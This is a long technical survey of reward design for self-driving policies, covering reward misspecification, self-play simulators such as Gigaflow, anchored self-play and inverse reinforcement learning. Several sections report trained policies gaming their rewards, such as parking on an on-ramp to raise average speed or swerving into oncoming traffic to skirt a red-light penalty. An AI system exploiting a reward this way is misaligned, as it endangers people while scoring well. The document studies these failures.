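Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, show how a plausible reward can produce a wrong ranking. They simulated a highway with an on-ramp. Most of the cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that makes a car go as fast as it can and slow down when it gets close to the car in front. A trained policy controlled the acceleration of the automated cars, based on the position and speed of each one and of the cars directly ahead of and behind it.

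The researchers wanted short commutes and little acceleration, but their reward replaced average commute time with a seemingly similar measure, the average speed of the traffic. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the automated car on the ramp and leave it there.

An invented example shows how a reward for average speed can favour stopping on the ramp over merging. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, the highway cars slow from 30 to 27 metres per second and the ramp car drives at 25, so the average speed is 26.9. If the ramp car stops, the average is 28.6, even though one car is standing still. Over three kilometres, merging gives an average commute of about 112 seconds. If the ramp car stops instead, the average commute exceeds this once that car's own trip takes more than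 about six minutes, and it keeps growing for as long as the car is stuck.

The change from merging to stopping was abrupt. Pan and colleagues call such a jump a phase transition, in which the written reward rises sharply and the intended reward falls once the network passes a certain size. Engineers who had watched only the small networks drive would have seen nothing wrong.

The policy trained on this ramp, so the scene was not new, but the designers of such a reward would not have foreseen how the policy behaved there. A team that upgrades its network can therefore encounter a failure it has never seen before, even if it keeps the same reward and roads.

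Not every wrong reward does harm. Of the four altered rewards Pan and colleagues tested in traffic, three led to worse results by the intended measure as the networks grew, including one that penalized lane changes too lightly and one that measured speed only near the merge. The fourth, which penalized acceleration too lightly, did not. Of the nine altered rewards they tested across traffic, epidemic policy, insulin doses and a video game, five led to worse results by the intended measure.

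The merging example is also extreme because it was the only case tested in which the written and intended rewards were negatively correlated, meaning that drives scoring higher on one tended to score lower on the other. In other cases, the policy exploited the written reward even though the two rewards were positively correlated. A high correlation in test drives is therefore weak evidence that a reward is safe to optimise.

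Automatic warnings did not work well on the ramp either. The researchers compared each policy's actions with those of a small, trusted policy and treated large differences as suspicious. The three measures of difference they tried gave a faulty policy a higher suspicion score than a sound one 53%, 55% and 71% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

### A written reward as evidence of intent

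Engineers cannot foresee every scene, but a car might at least take into account which scenes they had in mind. Inverse reward design, proposed by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, applies this idea by treating a written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted.

Their model describes a drive by a list of feature counts, φ, such as metres of progress and number of collisions. The return is *w* · φ, where *w* is the list of weights. The designer truly wants the weights *w*\* but writes down *w*′, having thought only about a training world *M*. The model assumes that designers tend to write weights that lead to good driving in that world:

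P(*w*′ | *w*\*, *M*) = exp(β *w*\* · φ′) / *Z*(*w*\*)

φ′ stands for the average feature counts of a car that optimises the written weights in *M*. The number β expresses how skilled the designer is. At zero the written weights are random, and at high values they are nearly always the best available. *Z*(*w*\*) adds up the same expression over all the weights that the designer could have written, so that the probabilities sum to 1. Bayes' rule then turns this around:

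P(*w*\* | *w*′, *M*) ∝ P(*w*′ | *w*\*, *M*) · P(*w*\*)

The written weights enter the formula only through the driving they produce in the training world. If that world has no obstacles, the car always drives zero metres in the opposite lane to pass one, so the true weight on those metres drops out of the first formula. If the designer tuned a lane penalty of 1 without a parked van in the training world, that value is no evidence against a true penalty of 100.

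A planner can account for this uncertainty by choosing a route that does well even under pessimistic weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid world with grass, dirt and a target. They added lava after the designer had written the reward. A robot that took the reward literally went straight through the lava, while the careful robot went around it. In another version, two sensors whose readings had always matched in training gave conflicting readings on some squares. The careful robot headed for a target where the readings matched.

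But the same caution keeps the car behind the parked van if the weight on the opposite lane might be −100. Waiting there is safer than pulling out blindly, but it isn't what anybody wants. The paper mentions that the car could ask for help, and a person would then supply the judgement that the reward lacked.

The method is also hard to scale. Computing *Z* exactly means solving a planning problem for every set of weights the designer could have written, so the method approximates it. The car also needs a description of the training world and has to plan with the inferred weights. Engineers who use a trained policy instead would have to build the uncertainty into its training.

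### The rarity of dangerous events

Even with a perfect reward, a driving system learns nothing about scenes it never encounters. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the root of the safety problem is the combination of rare dangerous events and enormously varied driving environments. They compare it to diagnosing a rare disease, where doctors have few cases to learn from and many variables to consider.

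In the comparison with hand-designed rewards, sober teenagers drive about 75,000 km per police-reported collision. At an average of 40 km/h, that is 1,875 hours, or 67.5 million decisions at ten a second. A policy trained on recordings of their driving would therefore learn almost entirely from routine situations. Scenes also vary too much for a log to cover. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a scene, such as whether it is raining or whether a van is blocking the lane, allow more than a million combinations, and most of the dangerous ones will be missing from any log.

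Engineers can also write test scenes by hand, but these cover only situations they can foresee. In self-play, copies of a policy share the simulated road and create difficult situations for one another that nobody scripted.

### Gigaflow

The strongest case for self-play comes from Gigaflow, a simulator built at Apple. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used it to train a policy over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving. Training took less than ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors and used no recordings of human drivers.

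Gigaflow runs 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. It stretches, shears and mirrors eight CARLA maps into 128 variants for these worlds. Road users start at random positions and travel to random goals. One network controls all of them, from pedestrians to trucks. It receives positions and speeds instead of camera images, and chooses among 12 combinations of forward and sideways jerk.

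The reward has nine terms. The software draws most of their weights at random for each road user, then fixes them at cautious values for the endurance test described below.

| Term | Points in training | Points in the endurance test |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or the destination | +1 | +1 |
| Collision at *v* metres per second | −(0 to 3) − 0.1*v* | −3 − 0.1*v* |
| Leaving the road | −(0 to 3) | −3 |
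| Crossing a stop line at a red light | −(0 to 1) | −1 |
| Exceeding a comfort limit, per step | −(0 to 0.1) | −0.05 |
| Reversing, per second | −(0.00025 to 0.0075) | −0.005 |
| Driving forwards above 2.5 m/s, per second | up to +0.0025 | up to +0.0025 |
| Time spent moving, per second | −0.000025 | −0.000025 |
| Lane position and direction | random weights | fixed weights |

With the cautious weights, the penalty for driving against the direction of the lane at 10 metres per second is about 0.28 points a second. Passing the parked van takes perhaps two seconds in the opposite lane, for a total penalty of 0.55 points. Reaching the destination adds 1 point, so this reward favours passing.

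Each road user has access to its own weights but not those of the others. Depending on their weights, some drive cautiously, others are likely to run red lights, and a few go against the traffic, so everyone else has to be ready for them. The researchers also created rare events that logs lack by having up to 5% of road users occasionally overlook other vehicles and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason.

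Most of the simulated driving is still routine. The researchers trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that uses each action's advantage, meaning how much better or worse the action turned out than the network had predicted. On average, they discarded about 80% of the steps because the advantage was close to zero. This more than doubled the speed of training and produced a better policy.

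Red lights show why the distinction between a policy and a planner matters. The discount factor is 0.999 per step of 0.3 seconds, so waiting reduces the value of the rest of the drive. If the rest is worth 3 points, a car scores higher by running the light and taking the 1-point penalty once the wait exceeds about two minutes, so the reward ranks the outcomes wrongly. The researchers avoided this problem by keeping red lights to at most ten seconds in training, and the trained policy still waited at much longer ones in tests. A planner that applied the same formula on the road would eventually run the light. The lack of long red lights in training helped here, because the policy learned to wait and never encountered a wait long enough for running the light to score higher.

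#### Results and test conditions

In the endurance test, the policy averaged more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of driving, between incidents, which included any collision or departure from the road. For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for American drivers, and 24,800 km per crash in a study of San Francisco.

However, the test was easier than the training. Every other driver was a copy of the same policy with the same cautious weights. The researchers removed the random disturbances to the cars' movement and the faulty traffic lights. They also cut the traffic to 50 vehicles per world, ran the policy 15 times a second instead of about three, and enlarged vehicles by 10 cm on each side in the policy's input. The distance and time imply an average speed of only about 20 km/h. The count is stricter than a police record, but it measures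 how well the policy drives among copies of itself rather than among people.

Tests with other traffic are more informative on that point. The policy scored 93 out of 100 on a set of CARLA routes, against 90 for the best earlier program in the same set-up. On nuPlan it scored 93.8, against 92.2 for the best earlier system. In 44,097 short scenes from Waymo's driving data it had 187 collisions, and the researchers judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. The other vehicles started from recorded positions but then followed versions of the Intelligent Driver Model, although the paper's abstract describes some of these tests as taking place among human drivers.

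Gigaflow's reward would do poorly on the indifference test, which asks how often a car may crash before it scores no better than a parked one. Even with the cautious weights, a collision at 10 metres per second loses only 4 points, as many as the car earns by reaching four goals. Yet the policy hardly ever crashed in the endurance test. A policy that maximises a reward may crash far less often than the test's threshold, because in ordinary traffic a driver can usually avoid a collision by losing a second or two, and even a modest penalty outweighs that delay. The small penalty becomes a problem when the policy must give up a lot of reward to avoid a crash.

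### Newer self-play systems

Gigaflow's training left out many things found on real roads. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) lists construction zones, clusters of crashed vehicles, cars parked at the kerb and jaywalking pedestrians. It generates such scenes automatically on maps from Waymo, nuPlan and CARLA, and trains a policy by self-play without human demonstrations. The policy is the first fully learned one to lead both a standard nuPlan test and InterPlan, which tests rare interactive situations. This is good evidence that simulation can supply missing training, but people still had to anticipate the kinds of situations to include.

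*SHRED* (2026) gives vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists different rewards, kinds of goals and ways of moving, whereas in Gigaflow a pedestrian moves like a very small car.

In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) transfer driving skills learned through self-play to a planner that uses camera images. They first train a teacher that receives exact positions, then train a camera-based student to copy it in a simplified world of boxes, and finally adapt the student's vision to real images. On HUGSIM, a closed-loop test with realistic images, the student averaged 38.5 points, compared with 35.7 for the same type of planner trained on human driving. But in the most difficult category, which matters most for unforeseen traffic, the student scored only 21.6, compared with 32.5 for the planner trained on human driving.

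*DriveZero* also uses a teacher and a camera-based student. Its default training controls one car among rule-based and replayed traffic, with self-play as an option that the team uses for real-world deployment. Its reward departs from the usual weighted sum:

*r* = *h* + (1 − *d*)(*g* + *q*₁*q*₂…*q*₆ / 110)

A serious event such as a collision brings the penalty *h*, sets *d* to 1 and ends the drive. Reaching the goal earns the bonus *g* once. The six scores *q*, each between 0 and 1, cover safety, compliance and comfort. They are multiplied, so a zero on any one of them cancels the other five in that step.

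The teacher policy scores higher on nuPlan than a replay of the logged human driving. But nuPlan's score is a hand-designed formula, with terms including collisions, progress and comfort, so the result means that the policy beats people at what the formula measures.

### The Tartu study

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried Gigaflow's approach, aiming to put a car on the streets of Tartu, Estonia. They trained two networks on a map of the city with 436 km of lanes. The networks scored 30 and 29 on the CARLA routes where Gigaflow's policy scored 93.

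Scale explains part of the gap. Each network has about 600,000 parameters, a tenth as many as Gigaflow's, and trained on 630 or 57 years of driving instead of 9,500. The networks had also never seen a CARLA map, whereas Gigaflow's policy had trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps. Another part of the gap concerns the reward. The second network, a Transformer, covered 84% of the route distance and collided with vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow's policy, but lost most of its points by breaking traffic rules.

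#### Red lights and stop signs

The researchers examined 110 of the Transformer's red-light violations and traced about 84% to a difference between the training and test definitions of the rule. In the Tartu simulator, where the policy was trained, a car breaks the rule if any part of it touches the stop line while the light is red. CARLA, where the policy was tested, also penalizes a car that has already crossed the line but has not fully entered the intersection when the light changes.

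The other 16% were reward hacking. The simulator's stop lines cover only the lane that leads into the intersection, so the policy swung into the oncoming lane, drove around the end of the line and avoided the penalty for crossing it. With the weights used in the tests, that penalty is 1 point. Driving against the lane's direction loses 0.25 points a second, so a two-second detour loses half as much as crossing the line. Waiting avoids both penalties but delays everything that comes afterwards.

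This ranking is wrong, and dangerous for anyone in the oncoming lane. The researchers suggest an additional penalty for driving through an intersection on a red light. They are puzzled that Gigaflow's policy rarely ran red lights, although its reward for them appears to be very similar. Evidently, not every policy trained with a gap in its reward learns to exploit it, so finding no problem in one policy is little evidence that the next will be free of it.

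The researchers neither rewarded stopping at stop signs nor penalized running them, because the map did not distinguish them from the much more common yield signs. The policy did not learn to stop at these signs, but it mostly learned to yield when other traffic required it. Of 117 stop-sign violations, 62% happened when no other vehicle required the car to wait. In another 24%, the car yielded before or after the sign. The remaining 14% were dangerous.

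The researchers also set up 63 encounters in which a car on a main road and one on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. There were no collisions, but in 59% of the encounters the car on the main road gave way to the car on the side road, which should have waited. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed the outcome only once. Copies of the policy had developed their own convention for who goes first, but it stops working when one of the drivers is a person who expects the other to obey the sign.

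Something similar happened in CARLA, in a scene much like the one with the parked van. The policy pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was approaching. Both braked in time, but then neither moved again, because CARLA's car was not programmed to resolve the standoff. The likely cause here is a gap in training, since the policy had practised mainly with partners that would make room.

#### The price of a crash

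The Tartu reward is simple enough to put through the indifference test. A collision subtracts *C*(1 + 0.1*v*) points, where *v* is the speed in metres per second and *C* is at most 1. At 10 metres per second and the highest *C*, a crash subtracts 2.0 points. Each waypoint adds 0.25, so the crash cancels out eight waypoints, the most a car receives.

Without the small terms for speed and lane position, a safe drive on a route with eight waypoints scores 2.0, a parked car scores 0, and a crash halfway scores 1.0 − 2.0 = −1.0. Driving therefore scores the same on average as staying parked when there is half a safe drive for every crash. That half drive and the half route before the crash cover eight waypoints in total. The waypoints are about five seconds apart, or 50 metres at this speed, so the indifference point is one collision every 400 metres. The drunk teenager drives 2,000 km per collision,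 which is 5,000 times as far.

This comparison understates how much a moving car has to lose. When *C* is 0.5 or higher, a collision ends the drive, and the car forfeits the points it would still have earned. If it could have reached another eight waypoints, it loses 4.0 points in total. When *C* is below 0.5, the car drives on after the collision and loses only the penalty. With *C* at 0.1, a car that crashes at 10 metres per second loses 0.2 points, less than one waypoint is worth.

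The training data show that the penalty matters, at least when it is low. In 49% of collisions, at least one of the two cars had a *C* below 0.1. If the weights made no difference, the figure would be about 19%. The penalty for hitting the edge of the road had a similar effect up to about 0.25. Raising it further made no difference, because leaving the road already brought no advantage.

Some of the remaining failures are not due to the reward. In 18% of the 56 failures the researchers examined in the Waymo scenes, the car drove too close to the edge of the road and hit it. The reward penalizes this, and the streets of Tartu also have edges, so the cause looks like poor generalisation or too little training.

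### Self-play with a little human driving

Self-play needs a way to learn the conventions people follow. Engineers can add reward terms for them one by one, but Sisask and colleagues could not find a general way to compute whether a car had properly yielded at a stop line. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) object that even Gigaflow's supposedly minimal reward required nine tuned terms. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, they use a reward with just three values: +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for colliding or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise.

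The conventions come from recordings. The researchers first train a network, called the anchor, to imitate a small amount of human driving. They then freeze it and train the policy by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the anchor:

loss = loss(PPO) + λ · KL(anchor ‖ policy)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

KL(anchor ‖ policy) = Σ anchor(*a*) · log [anchor(*a*) / policy(*a*)]

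The sum is over all actions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the vehicle is behind the van, another car is approaching, and the anchor gives waiting a probability of 80% and pulling out 20%. A policy that waits 70% of the time has a divergence of about 0.03. One that waits only 10% of the time has a divergence of about 1.36, so it is worth choosing only if pulling out earns enough points to make up for the larger penalty.

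To test the policies around people, the researchers placed them in recorded traffic, where other road users repeat their original movements and do not react. The score is the share of drives that reach the goal without colliding or leaving the road.

| Human driving used | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 0.967 |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 0.941 |
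| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.968 |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.973 |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 0.976 |

Anchoring self-play to half an hour of human driving cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, but the overall score hardly changed, partly because the cars left the road more than twice as often. An imitation model trained on 52 days of driving had an at-fault collision rate of 1.6% and a score of only 0.654. According to Cornelisse and colleagues, plain self-play tends to squeeze through narrow gaps, whereas the anchored policy waits for others to pass. The scenes last only nine seconds, though. Their starting positions and goals also come from human driving, so the method uses somewhat more human data than the half hour.

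Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACER*, use a much larger anchor, a traffic model already trained on real driving data. They also add its opinion of each action to the reward:

*r* = *r*(task) + α log *p*(*a* | *s*)

where *p* is the probability that the traffic model gives to the action. An action with a probability of 50% loses about 0.7α points, and one with a probability of 1% loses about 4.6α. In a Waymo test of how closely simulated traffic resembles real traffic, this raised the realism score from 0.710 for plain self-play to 0.741. A large imitation model reached 0.766 but ran about ten times more slowly. With the anchor in place, Chang and colleagues could even drop the reward for reaching the goal without a loss in performance. They still had to choose α and the penalties for collisions and leaving the road by hand.

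In both methods, the human data mainly supplies ordinary driving habits. At 40 km/h, half an hour of driving covers 20 km, which will almost never include a crash or even a near miss. The policy has to learn about danger from self-play, and in a dangerous scene the penalty pulls it towards the output of an anchor trained without such scenes. This may be why the anchored cars left the road more often. The off-road rate falls slightly as the anchor gets more data, but the differences between the anchored policies are within the margin of error.

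## Inferring a reward from human driving

Anchoring self-play to recorded driving reduces the number of reward terms, but engineers still have to write the rest. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is meant to infer the whole reward from the recordings, by searching for a formula that makes the recorded driving the best choice, or close to it. A program then trains a policy on that formula as if an engineer had written it.

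In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) explain why they would infer a reward from human driving. Both could drive competently, but they did not believe they could confidently write down a reward for driving well. People also teach teenagers to drive by demonstrating, rather than by giving them a list of reward weights.

### Matching the driver's averages

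Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described every reward function for which an observed policy is optimal. There are many, including one that is zero everywhere, under which all driving is equally good. To choose among them, they preferred a reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible. They tested this on small problems rather than on driving.

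Abbeel and Ng turned the idea into a way of learning to drive. Like inverse reward design, their method treats the reward as a weighted sum of features, *w* · φ(*s*), such as whether the car is in the right lane or has just hit another car. What matters about a policy is then how much of each feature it collects over a drive:

μ(π) = average of φ(*s*₀) + γφ(*s*₁) + γ²φ(*s*₂) + …

The expected return is *w* · μ(π). Two policies with the same μ therefore earn the same return whatever the weights are, so a car can do as well as the driver without anybody knowing what the driver wants. It only has to match the driver's feature counts. The algorithm does this in a loop:

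1. Start with any policy and measure its feature counts.
2. Find the weights under which the driver outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is small enough.
4. Otherwise, train a policy that is optimal for these weights, measure its feature counts, and return to step 2.

The result is a collection of policies. An engineer can watch them drive and pick one, or the car can select one at random at the start of each drive, with probabilities that reproduce the driver's average feature values. Random selection is mathematically sound but produces odd driving. If the feature is the distance to the car in front, a car that leaves 10 metres on half its drives and 30 on the other half has the same average as a driver who always leaves 20.

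Abbeel and Ng tested the method on a simulated three-lane highway. The car travelled at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, and could only choose whether to drive in one of the lanes or off the road on either side. Fifteen features described its lane and the distance to the nearest car in that lane. One of the researchers demonstrated each of five driving styles for two minutes, including undesirable ones such as "nasty" driving, which meant hitting as many cars as possible. After 30 rounds of the loop, the researchers picked a policy for each style by inspection, and each policy imitated its style. The "nasty" driver was in collision 11.7% of the time, and the policy trained on that driving was in collision 13.3% of the time.

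These are some of the weights behind the chosen policies:

| Style | Collision | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off road, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | −0.077 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.032 | −0.004 |
| Nasty | 0.234 | 0.009 | 0.049 | 0.058 | −0.006 |
| Middle lane only | 0.009 | −0.277 | 0.813 | −0.510 | −0.015 |

Most of the weights make sense. The nice driver avoids collisions and the nasty one seeks them. But in the bottom row, driving off the road on the right strangely loses only 0.015 points, while driving in the right lane loses 0.510. The demonstrator never left the middle lane, so the recording contained no evidence about which of the two is worse. If the middle lane were closed, a car following these weights would leave the road rather than move over one lane. Abbeel and Ng guarantee only that the policy performs about as well as the demonstrator, not that the weights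 are right.

### A probability for every drive

Real drivers don't do the same thing every time, and many different mixtures of policies can match their averages. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settled on one answer. Of all the probability distributions over drives that match the human feature counts, they chose the one that is otherwise as random as possible, so that it contains no preferences beyond those in the data. When each action has a certain outcome, the distribution has this form:

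P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ · *f*(ζ)) / *Z*(θ)

Here ζ is a whole drive, *f*(ζ) is its feature counts, θ is the list of weights, and *Z*(θ) is the sum of the same expression over all possible drives. Drives with equal rewards are equally likely, and each additional point of reward makes a drive about 2.7 times as likely.

To fit the weights, a program raises the probability of the recorded drives step by step. The direction of each step is simple:

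gradient = human feature counts − model feature counts

If people keep more distance than the model does, the weight on distance goes up. Once the counts from people and the model agree, the gradient is zero and the fitting stops.

Ziebart and colleagues applied this to taxi routes in Pittsburgh. They collected GPS traces from 25 drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, and modelled the road network as over 300,000 road segments. Each route had 22 features, such as its interstate mileage and number of hard left turns. They fitted the weights to a fifth of the usable trips and tested them on the other 7,403. The model's most likely route covered 78.8% of the driver's actual route by distance, compared with 72.4% for a model that always chose the fastest route. It matched at least 90% of the route on 53% of trips. The best rival IRL model did so on 51%, so most of the gain came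 from learning a reward at all rather than from this particular way of learning it.

### A training run inside every update

Both methods take a lot of computation because the program must work out how a car would drive each time the weights change. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes most IRL algorithms as a repeated pair of coupled steps of this kind. Abbeel and Ng could run 30 rounds because they solved a coarse version of a small problem. Ziebart and colleagues had an efficient algorithm that worked backwards and forwards through the road network, but they still limited it to reasonably good routes to save time. With a policy as slow to train as Gigaflow's, 30 rounds would take most of a year.

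Researchers have reduced the computation needed for the inner step. *Learning to Drive using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Deep Q-Networks*, a highway study from 2016, kept Abbeel and Ng's loop but approximated the value function with a neural network, which can handle many more states than a table. *HAD-Gen* (2025), a method for generating human-like traffic, replaces the sum over all possible drives with a sum over a sample. For each recorded trajectory, a planner generates smooth alternatives from the same starting point, and the method fits the weights to favor the recorded trajectory over these alternatives.

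The sampled curves limit what the weights can capture about the driver's preferences. If a car is behind a parked van and none of its sampled curves enters the opposite lane, waiting looks like the driver's only option, so we can't infer from the recording how the driver weighs lost time against oncoming traffic.

### Imitation without an explicit reward

In 2016, Ho and Ermon proposed generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which skips the search for weights. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) includes GAIL in the IRL family, although the method never produces an explicit reward function.

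GAIL trains two networks against each other. One is the driving policy. The other, the discriminator, receives a state and an action and estimates the probability *D*(*s*, *a*) that they came from a human rather than from the policy. The discriminator adjusts itself to make the following quantity as large as possible, and the policy adjusts itself to make it as small as possible:

average over human driving of log *D*(*s*, *a*) + average over the policy's driving of log(1 − *D*(*s*, *a*))

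In each round, the policy drives in a simulator, and the discriminator learns to distinguish that driving from the human recordings. Reinforcement learning then updates the policy, using a score that is high wherever the discriminator classifies its driving as human. Each round changes both networks only slightly, so no round requires a complete training run. Because the policy drives during training, it also encounters the consequences of its own mistakes. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, describes this closed-loop training as a common trait of adversarial methods.

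If training succeeds completely, the policy visits the same states and takes the same actions as often as the human drivers do. This amounts to feature matching in which a network learns the features. The discriminator then can't distinguish the policy from the drivers, so *D* is 0.5 everywhere. Because it gives the same score to passing the van, waiting behind it and hitting it, an engineer can't use it to train another policy in a new town.

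Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) gives the discriminator a structure that leaves a reward behind:

*D* = exp(*f*) / (exp(*f*) + π(*a* | *s*)), where *f* = *r*(*s*, *a*) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

The last two terms are a form of shaping that Ng, Harada and Russell showed does not change the optimal policy, and the network *r* is the reward to keep. The policy usually trains on log *D* − log(1 − *D*), which equals *f* − log π(*a* | *s*).

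This score can favour crashing. If the discriminator assigns a 90% probability that a step came from the policy, the score for that step is log(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2. At ten steps a second, the car loses about 22 points every second, and a crash stops the loss by ending the drive. The audited roundabout reward had the same flaw. *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (2025) describes the effect in traffic simulation, where a better discriminator weakens the policy's incentive to avoid collisions. It adds an offset that keeps the average score near a chosen target. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) uses a fixed constant of 5 for the same purpose. It also adds random noise to the human actions so that the discriminator can't identify human driving simply by its steadiness. Both fixes are sensible, but they still require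 an engineer to decide how many points another moment without a crash is worth.

*IRL-VLA* (2025) also shows how loosely researchers use the name IRL. It trains a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and text into driving commands. The model first imitates recorded driving. A second network then scores its plans during reinforcement learning, so no simulator has to produce new camera images. The paper describes this second network as a reward model built by IRL. The system came second in a 2025 challenge on NAVSIM v2, a benchmark for driving plans, with a score of 45.0. Like nuPlan's, that score comes from a hand-designed formula, so it is weak evidence that the learned reward reflects what people want.

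### The same van with more time to save

The main argument for recovering a reward rather than copying actions is that the reward may still apply when the traffic changes. Abbeel and Ng point out that repeating a recorded path on a highway would fail because the other cars are in different places each time. They regard the reward as the most "succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The Pittsburgh taxis offer some support, since one set of weights served every destination, and each destination is a different route-finding problem. In a grid world with 64 regions, Abbeel and Ng's method needed far fewer demonstrations to approach the expert's score than methods that copied the expert's actions. However, that expert was maximising a weighted sum of the features the program had been given, and we cannot assume that human drivers do the same.

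A reward only carries over if it is the right one, and many wrong ones fit the same driving. Suppose that passing the parked van saves 5 seconds and adds one unit of closeness to oncoming traffic, and that a driver passes 1 time in 10. Let *a* be the value of a second saved and *b* the penalty for a unit of closeness. Waiting scores zero, so the maximum-entropy model gives

P(pass) = exp(5*a* − *b*) / (1 + exp(5*a* − *b*))

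This equals 10% when 5*a* − *b* = −2.2. A million more recordings of the same scene would measure the −2.2 more precisely, but they could not separate *a* from *b*. The difference becomes important at a longer obstruction, where passing saves 20 seconds at the same closeness:

| Weights | Passes to save 5 s | Passes to save 20 s |
|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0, *b* = 2.2 | 10% | 10% |
| *a* = 1, *b* = 7.2 | 10% | almost always |
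| *a* = −0.42, *b* = 0.08 | 10% | 0.02% |

The bottom row describes a driver who dislikes saving time. The gradient produces this absurd-looking result if the fitting starts with both weights at zero. With zero weights, the model passes in half of encounters, which saves an average of 2.5 seconds per encounter and adds 0.5 units of closeness, while the human averages are 0.5 seconds and 0.1 units. The gradient therefore lowers *a* by 2 for every 0.4 that it raises *b*, and it keeps this ratio until the model passes in 1 of 10 encounters. A pass saves more seconds than it adds units of closeness, so changing the weight on seconds is the fastest way to reduce passing.

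### What behaviour cannot identify

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly how much about the reward remains undetermined with unlimited data. It assumes that the driver makes better choices more often than worse ones, according to a known formula. Even then, the reward could be changed in several ways and still fit the recorded drives equally well.

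One ambiguity is the harmless kind of shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged, even on new roads. The recordings also don't determine the rewards for scenes that never come up in them, and this ambiguity matters. If no obstruction in the recordings delayed the driver by 20 seconds, the data don't determine what the driver would do at one that did. Assuming that reward is a weighted sum of seconds and closeness narrows the possibilities, but not by enough, as the table shows.

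A less obvious gap appears when an action can have more than one outcome. Suppose that pulling out on a dry road leads to a smooth pass 90% of the time and to emergency braking 10% of the time. A reward of +1 for the smooth pass and −4 for the braking averages 0.5. So does a reward of 0 for the smooth pass and +5 for the braking, so a driver with either reward makes the same choices on a dry road. If rain raises the chance of emergency braking to 50%, the average falls to −1.5 under the sensible reward and rises to 2.5 under the perverse one. Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen wherever the odds differ between the old environment and the new one. For any average we choose for those states and actions in the new environment, some reward that fits the old data perfectly will produce it.

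Most of the possible rewards lead to the same best policy on the roads where the recordings were made, so a car can still drive well there despite the ambiguity. Copying the driver also works best on those roads. The ambiguity weakens IRL mainly in new traffic, where IRL was supposed to do better than copying.

A driver who never makes mistakes would be harder to learn from than one who sometimes does. If a driver passes 1 time in 10 and otherwise waits, we can infer that waiting is worth 2.2 points more than passing. If the driver always waited, we could infer that waiting is worth more, but not how much more.

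Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the driver's mistakes follow a known formula. They treat behaviour as the result of a reward *R* and a planner *p*, which stands for all the ways a person turns wishes into actions, including biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, *p*(*R*), and for any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour. A driver who waits behind the van may value safety and plan well, may want a head-on collision but plan so badly that every action achieves the opposite, or may want nothing and follow fixed habits.

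Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the silly ones. The explanation with reversed wishes and reversed planning is about as simple as the sensible one, and an explanation in which the person gets a point for doing whatever they do is simpler than any realistic account of human biases. Watching the driver in more places doesn't help either, because each explanation fits everything the driver would do in any situation. Choosing between them requires what they call normative assumptions, which are judgements about what people want or how they err that no observation can supply.

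The driver who passes 1 time in 10 may dislike being close to oncoming traffic, or may be poor at judging its speed. IRL with the usual noise formula would treat the poor judgement as a preference, and a car using the inferred reward would then keep waiting unnecessarily, even with accurate sensors. This error is more worrying than inferring that drivers want to crash, because car designers would reject that conclusion.

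### Ways to narrow the choice

More varied scenes help if we assume the driver is roughly rational. Suppose the same driver passes 9 times in 10 when passing saves 20 seconds. Then 20*a* − *b* = 2.2, which together with 5*a* − *b* = −2.2 gives *a* = 0.29 and *b* = 3.7. Two scenes are enough because the time saved differs so much between them, whereas a hundred vans that each delay the driver by between 4.9 and 5.1 seconds would barely help.

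Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this to decide which demonstrations to request. Their method first cycles through all the available environments until it has a usable estimate of the reward. It then requests each demonstration in the environment that would add most to what it has already learned. After enough rounds, the loss from using the learned reward in any of these environments shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of rounds, regardless of how many environments there are. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods to learn an equally transferable reward.

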